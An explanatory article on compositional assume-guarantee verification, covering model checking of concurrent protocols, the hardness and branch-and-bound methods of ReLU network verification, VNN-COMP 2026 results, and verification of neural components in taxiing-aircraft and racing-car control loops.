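# Compositional verification of neural networks

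## Why does splitting a problem make verification easier?

Compositional verification proves that a large system behaves correctly by proving smaller statements about its parts and then combining them. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and for programs whose components run at the same time. Researchers have since tried to apply it to neural networks.

In verification, a property is a statement of the form "whenever the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". For example, one property of a circuit that adds two 32-bit whole numbers is that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100, the output lies between 0 and 200. A broader property is that the output is the correct sum for every pair of inputs. Testing every pair is impractical, because there are 2^64 of them (about 1.8 × 10^19), and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years.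 A million successful tests could therefore easily miss an error that appears only for a few unusual pairs.

A proof that a system has a property covers every permitted input. A computer can sometimes find one by enumeration, which means checking each input in turn. Other proofs handle all the inputs together. For example, x² + 1 is at least 1 for every real x because a square is never negative. A verifier is a program that looks for a proof in either way, and it is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Model checkers, the classic verifiers for finite systems, rely mostly on enumeration. They visit every state the system can reach and look for one that breaks the property.

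### How the cases multiply

Suppose a machine has three modules, each with 20 on/off switches. Each module has 2^20 possible states, or 1,048,576. Any state of one module can occur alongside any state of the others, so the whole machine has 2^20 × 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^60 joint states, about 10^18. Checking them all at a billion states a second takes more than 36 years. If the computer can check the modules one at a time, it has only 3 × 2^20 states to check, about 3 million, which takes roughly three milliseconds. Adding a fourth module of the same size multiplies the number of joint states by about a million but adds only about a million states to the separate checks.

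This growth is usually called state explosion. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) attributes it to the same multiplication, in which the size of a concurrent system is the product of the sizes of its components.

A module checked by itself still receives signals from its neighbours, so the check has to cover every state of the module under every combination of those signals. Five incoming wires have 32 combinations, so there are 2^25 cases per module and about 100 million for all three, which is still very few. With 20 incoming wires the total rises to about 3 × 10^12, and with 40 each module has as many cases as the whole machine did. The work saved by splitting therefore depends on how much passes between the parts and how much one can establish about it in advance.

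Real systems do not reach every joint state, since their components constrain one another, but the number they do reach still grows steeply. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) gives figures for two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database has a resource manager, which reports to a central transaction manager when it is prepared. The transaction manager tells them all to commit if every one is prepared, and to abort otherwise. The property to prove is that no two resource managers ever disagree about the outcome. With nine resource managers, the model checker TLC proved this after generating over 10 million states in nearly ten minutes. With ten, it had checked more than 48 million states after an hour and had not finished. After the protocol was split into four components (the resource managers, the network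 and two halves of the transaction manager), the ten-manager case took 92 seconds and never involved more than 261,002 states.

### The assume-guarantee rule

To check a part alone, one needs a way to write down what the part may take for granted. The standard device is a triple. ⟨A, M, G⟩ means that whenever the input of module M satisfies condition A, its output satisfies condition G. A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. Now let M1 pass its output to M2. The assume-guarantee rule is:

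from ⟨A, M1, I⟩ and ⟨I, M2, G⟩, conclude ⟨A, M2 after M1, G⟩.

If an input x satisfies A, then by the triple for M1, M1(x) satisfies I. The triple for M2 covers every input that satisfies I, so M2(M1(x)) satisfies G. I is called the interface condition, a statement about the values passed between two parts, which the first part guarantees and the second assumes. A chain of n modules needs n triples and n − 1 interface conditions. Monolithic verification instead analyses the whole system at once and needs no interface conditions.

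Proving the triple for M2 doesn't require looking inside M1. If an engineer replaces M1 with a faster version, only ⟨A, M1, I⟩ needs a new proof.

A two-line program illustrates the rule. M1 reads an integer x and computes y = x² + 1. M2 reads y and computes z = 100 / y. The assumption A is that x lies between −100 and 100, and the goal G is that 0 < z ≤ 100.

Alone, M2 fails. Given y = 0 it divides by zero, and given y = −1 it returns −100. Neither value can ever arrive from M1, but a verifier that sees only M2 has no means of excluding them. Add the interface condition "y is at least 1" and M2 passes, since 100 divided by a number that is at least 1 is positive and at most 100. M1 guarantees the condition, since a square is never negative. Both triples hold, and so does the property of the whole program. Other choices of I turn out differently:

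| Interface condition I | Does M1 guarantee it? | Does M2 reach G under it? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no: y = 0, y = −1 |
| y ≥ 0 (too weak) | yes | no: y = 0 |
| y ≥ 1 | yes | yes |
| y ≥ 2 (too strong) | no: x = 0 gives y = 1 | yes |
| y is one of 1, 2, 5, 10, …, 10001 | yes | yes |

A compositional proof of a correct program fails if the condition is too weak and allows values on which M2 fails, or if it is so strong that M2 is easy to verify but M1 does not satisfy it. A failed proof is therefore not by itself evidence of a bug.

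A condition works exactly when it admits every value M1 can produce and no value on which M2 fails. The widest here is y ≥ 1, which *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) would call the weakest assumption. If M1 violates even this condition, the program really is wrong. The narrowest is the last row of the table, which lists all 101 values that M1 can produce. An exact description like this always works when the property is true, but it defeats the purpose because whoever checks M2 must then deal with all the detail of M1. The goal is a short condition between the two.

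### From hand-written to learned assumptions

For programs that run one step after another, the rule is close to one Tony Hoare published in 1969 in his logic of programs, where a condition that holds after one instruction serves as the starting condition of the next. Concurrent components are harder, because each sends to and receives from the others. Suppose component P behaves well provided Q does, and Q behaves well provided P does. Both statements are true even if P and Q both misbehave, so together they don't prove that either component behaves well.

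Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy dealt with this in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. They require each process to meet its guarantee for one step longer than its environment has met the corresponding assumption. Good behaviour at the start then carries over to every later step by induction. Eugene Stark gave a more general technique in 1985, which also covered guarantees that something will eventually happen, such as every request getting an answer. Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames credits the assume-guarantee idea to Cliff Jones (1983) and Amir Pnueli (1985) in the slides for *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

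All of these methods required the person doing the proof to find the assumptions, which limited their use for two decades. From 2003 on, Păsăreanu and her co-workers automated this step with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that reconstructs an unknown finite-state machine from answers to questions about it. In their setting, the unknown machine is the weakest assumption, and a model checker supplies the answers.

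Their example is a channel with two components. Input takes in an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The proof needs an assumption about Output, and L* generated a candidate. The model checker found that Input could still break the property under this candidate, because an acknowledgement could arrive before any output and Input would then take in a second item. L* generated a stricter assumption that excluded this sequence. Input satisfied the property under the new assumption, and the model checker confirmed that Output met it, which completed the proof.

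The researchers then swapped in a version of Output that accepts several items before it outputs anything. This version allows the sequence send, send, output, which violates the assumption. The sequence is harmless because Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement between sends, so this time the assumption was too strong. Two more rounds weakened it enough. The procedure always terminates with either a proof or a real counterexample, and if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses.

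### Does it save work in practice?

Once computers could generate the assumptions, researchers could measure whether the method saves computing resources. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every way of dividing each system in a set of concurrent systems into two subsystems. They learned the assumptions automatically, checked properties of each system with two verifiers (FLAVERS and LTSA), and compared the resources used with those needed for monolithic verification. They then enlarged the systems by adding repeated tasks, such as more customers in a model of a self-service petrol station, to see which approach failed first.

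Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle a larger system than monolithic verification in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. In the 2006 conference version of the study, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke wrote that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the approach.

The study's design favored the method by counting splits that might be hard to find. A system of ten components can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and no engineer would try them all on a large system. The design also put the method at a disadvantage by requiring the learned assumptions to cover every action that the two halves shared. Păsăreanu and colleagues later relaxed that requirement. Their refined procedure begins with the few shared actions that appear in the property and adds others only when a proof attempt fails because they are missing. In a small system of two clients and a server,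 this cut the assumption from eight states to three. On a model of flight software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, with three users competing for shared resources, the old procedure had reached 377 states when it hit the 30-minute limit, while the refined one needed 8 states and 12 seconds.

In the same experiments, however, monolithic checking was faster on 15 of the 16 configurations when Păsăreanu and colleagues split the systems into all their components, often by a factor of ten or more. The exception was the largest rover model, with six users, on which monolithic checking ran out of memory and the refined method finished in 92 seconds. With five users, monolithic checking took 28 seconds and the refined method 35. Learning an assumption adds a fixed overhead that outweighs the savings on small systems, and the benefit appears only where the joint state count is about to become unmanageable.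 That point varies a great deal between systems. One of the test systems was a graphical user interface, which the researchers enlarged by adding components called artists. On one of its properties, the refined method ran out of time with three artists, while monolithic checking still took under two seconds with five.

Later work suggests that much depends on the choice of parts. Dardik and colleagues first break a protocol into the smallest pieces they can and then regroup the pieces before checking. With regroupings chosen by hand, their tool finished 29 of 33 benchmark protocols and TLC finished 24, and each was faster on 14. Their tool beat TLC on every protocol that broke into at least four pieces. Larger parts were sometimes faster to check. For two-phase commit with ten resource managers, a regrouping into larger parts took 68 seconds and the four-way split took 92, even though the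 regrouping visited more states (481,550 against 261,002). An automatic version, which runs four regroupings in parallel, including the undivided system, finished 32 of the 33 protocols.

Splitting can also help with methods that don't enumerate states. A common way to prove a protocol safe for any number of participants is to find an inductive invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the safety property. These statements get long because every possible step of every component has to preserve them. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for a separate invariant for each component, which only that component's steps have to preserve.

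On two-phase commit, their search took 34.8 seconds for the whole protocol and 30.4 seconds for the slowest of its three components. Splitting saves time here only if the searches run in parallel, since two of them together took 45.9 seconds. The proofs were shorter, however, and the method also handled a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses, though the researchers had to do part of the work by hand. To their knowledge, no automatic tool could handle that protocol whole.

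### What a decomposition needs

Compositional verification first requires dividing a system into parts that one can analyse separately and that together make up the whole. A protocol usually has such parts because its participants are separate machines, but dividing it still takes judgement. Dardik and colleagues say that research on automating this division has had limited success, and Dardik and Kang divided their protocols by hand.

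Splitting a problem also helps only if the interface condition between the parts is short. In the two-phase commit proof, the resource managers' side uses only two facts about the transaction manager: if it has told anyone to commit, then everyone has reported being prepared, and if it has told anyone to abort, it has told no one to commit. Where no such summary exists, the condition grows until it reproduces the component it was supposed to replace, and verification becomes as hard as it was before the split. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for the real components.

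Finally, each part needs its own specification, which the property of the whole does not provide. For example, "no two resource managers disagree" does not mention the transaction manager. Dardik and Kang had to work out for themselves what the transaction manager must guarantee for that property to hold, and they call discovering such conditions automatically a significant research problem in its own right. They could write the conditions because they knew what a transaction manager is for. The layers of a neural network usually have no such predefined role, since training adjusts all the weights together to optimize a single overall score.

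## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In principle, these layers are the chain of modules that the assume-guarantee rule needs, but most verifiers analyse the whole chain at once. How they do this explains why large networks take so much computation to verify, and how much of it might be avoided by splitting the networks into parts.

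### ReLU networks and local robustness

Each neuron in a layer multiplies the layer's inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function, which in a ReLU network is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). A ReLU is either off (output 0) or on (output x). The last layer usually omits this function. Training sets the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, and verification starts once they are fixed.

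Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2), c = ReLU(−x2), output = a + b − c.

Since b − c always equals x2, the output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. For the inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. It seems to compute roughly the maximum, but this isn't apparent from the weights. Trained networks are similar, but have thousands or millions of weights.

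It is often unclear what to prove about a neural network. Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that people use networks to recognise cats precisely because they can't define the task mathematically. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties. The standard one is local robustness, which means that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer on a given input. For an image, the size is usually the most that each pixel value may change. A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the answer is right, and a proof for one image doesn't apply to another.

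### Why exact proof is a search

If every ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, each one is linear, so the whole network is too. Linear programming can then quickly find the exact largest possible output. An exact verifier could do this for every on/off pattern, but n ReLUs have 2^n patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, so there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, solves the linear part of the problem first and fixes a ReLU's state only when it can't make progress otherwise. Many ReLUs never had to be fixed in this way. The paper proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

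They also showed why no method is likely to be fast on every network. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem. Finding a counterexample to a property is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

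To show that the search is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

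y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. If all three are 0, then y = 0. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, so its output is n exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays below n could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the last step is to exclude these. Katz and colleagues add a small circuit to do this, but the one in their appendix doesn't work, because it outputs 0 for an input of 0.5, and 0 is within the range they allow. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 does work, because the expression rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, which leaves only the two endpoints.

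Later work proved the result for much simpler networks. *Reachability* here means asking whether some permitted input leads to a given set of outputs, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this is hard with a single layer of ReLUs and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for narrow networks by packing all the variables of a formula into the base-4 digits of one input number. Cutting a deep network into single layers therefore leaves pieces that are still hard in the worst case. What it can change is the exponent. Ten blocks of 30 ReLUs have about 10^10 patterns between them, against 10^90 for the 300 together, provided someone can find good interface conditions. (A block is a run of consecutive layers treated as one part.)

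*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving that no counterexample exists is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A single counterexample refutes a property, but no known form of proof stays short for every true property.

### Branch and bound, worked by hand

Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The verifier splits the problem into cases and keeps a list of those still to be proved. It takes a case from the list and computes bounds on the network's output in that case. If the bounds rule out a violation, it closes the case. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports that input. Otherwise it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. The property is proved once every case is closed.

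Suppose a program raises an alarm whenever the output of the maximum network exceeds 1. At the input (0, 0) the output is 0, so there is no alarm. Local robustness at this input for perturbations up to 1 means that the output is at most 1 whenever x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. This is true because the larger of two such numbers is at most 1, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

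A verifier usually tries a few inputs first. Here (1, −1) and (1, 1) both give exactly 1, so neither is a counterexample. If the permitted perturbation had been 1.1, the input (1.1, 0) would have been one.

The next step is to compute bounds. The simplest are interval bounds, which record only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. They give an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly others. Since x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2. Both b and c lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, which is too high to prove the property.

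Tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs gives tighter bounds. All three ReLUs are unstable, meaning that the current bounds allow each to be on for some permitted inputs and off for others. If the input s of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, its output is never above the straight line u(s − l)/(u − l). This line is the upper half of the relaxation described in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025). Here it gives a ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x2 + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, the x2 terms cancel, and since c ≥ 0, the output is at most x1/2 + 3/2, hence at most 2. This improves on the bound of 3 but is still too weak to prove the property.

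So the verifier splits on whether a is on or off. If a is off, the output is b − c, and interval bounds show that this is at most 1. If a is on, the output is x1 − x2 + b − c, and the best linear bound is 1.5. That case needs another split, on the sign of x2, which determines whether b and c are on or off. In both halves the output is x1, which is at most 1.

| Case | Upper bound on the output | Closed? |
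|---|---|---|
| no split, interval bounds | 3 | no |
| no split, linear bounds | 2 | no |
| a off | 1 | yes |
| a on | 1.5 | no |
| a on, x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | yes |
| a on, x2 < 0 | 1 | yes |

The three closed cases cover every permitted input, so the property holds. Three ReLUs can have up to eight activation patterns, but the proof needed only three cases. Splitting on x2 first would have required four, because both halves would then need a further split on a. Much of the engineering in modern verifiers goes into choosing good splits and computing bounds quickly.

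A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the state of a ReLU. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. It helps less when the input is an image, because an image has thousands of pixels and halving the range of one changes very little.

### Dividing by cases, by simplification or by parts

Branch and bound splits the set of inputs into cases but does not split the network. Fixing a ReLU removes only one nonlinearity, so the verifier must still carry bounds through every layer for each case. Every additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, which multiply much as the joint states of concurrent modules do. Elsaleh and colleagues store combinations of ReLU states found to be impossible and reuse them for narrower queries about the same network, which made their verifier up to 1.9 times faster. This does not improve the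 worst case for a single query.

Another approach replaces the network with a smaller one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the proof into two parts. One shows that the small network has the property. The other shows that the small network over-approximates the original, meaning that any behavior impossible for the small network is also impossible for the original. The two proofs are independent, so different tools could produce them.

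In the maximum network, for example, b and c both lie between 0 and 1, so b − c lies between −1 and 1. Deleting both neurons and adding that interval to the output turns a + b − c into a + [−1, 1]. For the input (1, −1) the smaller network now returns the range from 1 to 3, which violates the limit. The original network returns 1, so the violation is spurious, and the verifier has to restore some of the detail and try again. In larger networks the method merges neurons with similar bounds, which loses less precision. A verifier's proof, the record it keeps for an independent checker, grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues hoped that the method would make proofs smaller, but they had not yet run experiments.

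The compositional approach cuts the network into blocks and proves a triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ for each. Cutting the maximum network just before its output gives one block that computes a, b and c and another that computes a + b − c. If the interface condition is just the interval bounds on a, b and c, it allows a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. The first block never produces these values together, but they give an output of 3, so the proof fails. The condition a + b − c ≤ 1 would work, but proving that the first block guarantees it is the original problem again. Whether a simple condition exists between these two depends on how much precision each layer's bounds lose. CoVeNN, a verifier that applies assume-guarantee reasoning to trained networks, needs to find such conditions. Branch and bound can still verify each block, which is itself a small network.

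### What verifiers could do in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

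The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with about 2,650 each. The best tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound.

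The performance of an entry called SuperSimple suggests how much splitting helps. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds for the undivided problem, and stops if the bounds don't suffice. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
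|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 6 fully connected layers | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100, 19 to 21 layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet, 19 layers | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, 2 or 3 layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
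| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

ACAS Xu shows the progress best. Some of its 186 problems originally took days or never finished, and three tools now solve each of them within two minutes. Another benchmark consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas converted into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proof, and four tools solved them all. The formulas had at most 100 variables, so this result doesn't contradict NP-completeness, which concerns how worst-case solving time grows with problem size.

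The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many nonlinear functions the permitted inputs leave undecided. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the property harder to prove. A vision transformer contains softmax and other functions that don't become linear after a simple on/off split.

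No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and all 36 solutions there were counterexamples. Another benchmark used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. While preparing it, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for one network. The 60 competition problems deliberately over-represent the slow ones, and the winner solved 38.

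A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than α,β-CROWN, but this result is uncertain because false proofs are hard to detect on this benchmark. The organisers can identify one only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most problems with counterexamples. The designers acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

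### How far this is from language models

Deployed language models have billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions. The largest network in the table has 138 million, and the table's transformers have fewer than 80,000. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The property to prove is also harder to define for language. Local robustness has a precise definition for pixels, but nobody has written down the set of all harmless rewordings of a sentence.

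One benchmark, safeNLP, deals with text. One of its two classifiers detects when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes that list as input. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems and found that in 662 of them it does not.

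The 418 proofs cover only the classifier, which is tiny compared with the language model that supplies its inputs. In the assume-guarantee rule, they establish ⟨I, M2, G⟩, where I is the box. Nobody has proved that the language model puts every rewording inside the box, and a phrase the designers didn't think of could land outside it.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers typically store numbers in 32 bits and round after each operation. A property proved on real numbers may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign never decreases on real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value is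 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at a number about 0.000003 larger.

Differences this small can add up over many layers. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, so two implementations of the same network can give different outputs. According to Manino and colleagues, these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. A proof still holds if its margin is larger than the worst rounding error, but someone has to bound that error for the particular software and hardware. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, take rounding into account.

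Rounding is also a problem for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its condition exactly. If the resulting output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

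The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

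## Can the network be verified as one part of a larger system?

A network in a car or an aircraft works alongside ordinary software and machinery, and the system's engineers decide what passes between these components. For example, a network might take camera images of a taxiway as input and output the plane's distance from the centre line in metres. Because that distance has a physical meaning, an engineer can write an interface condition for it, which is rarely possible for the values passed between layers inside a network.

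A typical system of this kind is a loop of four components. A sensor, such as a camera, records its surroundings. A perception network turns the recording into an estimate of the situation, such as a plane's position. A controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, a model of how the vehicle moves, turn the command into a new position, from which the sensor records again.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed verifying the conventional components (controller and dynamics) separately from the network. Their example is an emergency braking system that must stop the car within three seconds whenever a traffic light is red. A model checker can prove that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network reports red. The other half of the proof is that the network reports red whenever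 the light is red, which would require a definition of every image that shows a red light.

Nobody has such a definition, so they used something weaker. They group training examples that lie close together and share a label, then use Reluplex to try to prove that the network gives that label everywhere in a region around the group. They tested this on an ACAS Xu network, which doesn't process images. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they proved guarantees for 177 regions. In 125 of them the network always gives the right answer, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. Inputs outside these regions have no guarantee, so they recommended a guard that watches for such inputs at run time and triggers a fail-safe action.

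### Working out what the network may get wrong

The 2018 proposal left open how guarantees about scattered regions could establish that the whole vehicle is safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead started from the safety property and computed what the network has to do for that property to hold.

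The case study is an experimental system that steers a taxiing plane along the centre line. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

One approach models the controller and the plane as a finite-state machine and leaves out the camera and the network, so the controller can receive any estimate at any time. An algorithm marks the states that break a limit and works backwards to find the estimates that lead to them. Removing these estimates leaves the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that are certain to keep the plane safe.

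The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). That makes nine possible estimates. The controller has only three commands, and each command is its response to three of the nine. Whether an estimate is safe depends only on the command it produces:

| Where the modelled plane is | Commands that keep it safe |
|---|---|
| centre, heading straight | any |
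| right, heading right | turn left |
| right, heading straight | turn left, go straight |
| centre, heading left | turn right, go straight |

The three remaining cases are mirror images of the last three rows. Suppose the plane is in the centre and the network wrongly places it on the left. The controller turns right, and the plane moves to the right-hand side with its nose pointing right. It is still on the taxiway, so one mistake does no harm. But at the next step only a left turn is safe, so the network must give one of the three estimates that produce a left turn, though not necessarily the correct one. This requirement is looser than accuracy, and the researchers suggest using it to train and test networks. Their industrial partner already uses such conditions to help work out requirements for its networks.

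The assumption in this version has 7 states, while the model of controller and plane has 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model 92,709, and a laptop computed the assumption in 82 seconds. At every size tested, the assumption has as many states as there are combinations of position and heading that the modelled plane can reach. This is because the model starts the plane at a known place and gives each command exactly one result. Anyone who knows the sequence of estimates therefore knows the commands, and can work out where the modelled plane is from them alone.

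Păsăreanu and colleagues used the assumption as a run-time monitor instead of proving that TaxiNet satisfies it. They considered a proof infeasible because it would need a mathematical model of the camera, the light and everything else that affects the picture. The monitor checks each estimate, and the system aborts if an estimate breaks the assumption. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, confirmed that the model with the monitor never breaks either limit.

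They then estimated how often the monitor would intervene, using error rates from 11,108 images. Some of these rates are high. When the plane was on the left, for example, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. They compared two versions of the network, and with both, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly with the more accurate one. The monitor therefore keeps the plane safe by stopping it, which is a reasonable fallback on a taxiway but would not be in the air.

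### Proving one stretch of track at a time

In other systems the network chooses the commands itself. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car that measures its distance from the walls with laser rays (LiDAR). The goal is to prove that the car never hits a wall. A verifier can over-approximate the set of positions the car might reach and follow that set forward in time, but the error accumulates with every step, and over a long track the set becomes too large to prove anything.

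They therefore divided the task by track segment, of which there are five kinds: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. For each kind, they found an entry region and an exit region and proved that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall. They chose the regions so that a car leaving any segment is inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next. This applies the assume-guarantee rule along the track, with the regions as interface conditions. The car can safely complete any sequence of the five segments, so new tracks built from them don't need to be verified separately.

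The division also made training easier. They trained two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, one for the 90-degree right turn and one for the 120-degree right turn. They mirrored both for left turns and used the 90-degree network on the straights. They also trained single networks for a whole example track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none completed a lap safely. In the divided version, additional small networks identify the segment type from the laser readings. These networks sometimes misidentify it, for example when a turn is still far away, so the proofs cover the complete controller, including these errors.

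The method requires the car to enter precisely and takes a lot of computing time. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the computed entry region requires the car to be between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall and to point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The verification splits each turn into 1,000 cases to keep the error small. The average case took 6 to 12 hours, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of running time in total, spread over an 80-core machine.

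The neural networks took only about 5% of this time. Most of the rest went to the car's motion and the lasers, since a ray that might hit either of two walls creates separate cases to check. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays, so the simulated car has 21 rays, while the real sensor has 1,081.

### Proving safety for every future step

Ivanov and colleagues use induction over segments. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses induction over single time steps, with an inductive invariant. For a controller, the invariant is a set of states, and it guarantees safety for an unlimited time.

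The difficult part is proving that no step leaves this set, because a single step involves both the network and its surroundings. General-purpose solvers can't cope with the size of the network. Network verifiers can't express the motion, such as x′ = x + 0.1a, where x is the current position, a is the network's output and x′ is the next position. Zhou and Tripakis put an interface condition between the two, which they call a bridge:

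- if the state is in the invariant and the network computes a from it, then the bridge holds;
- if the bridge holds and the system moves according to a, then the next state is in the invariant.

A network verifier can prove the first statement and a general-purpose solver the second.

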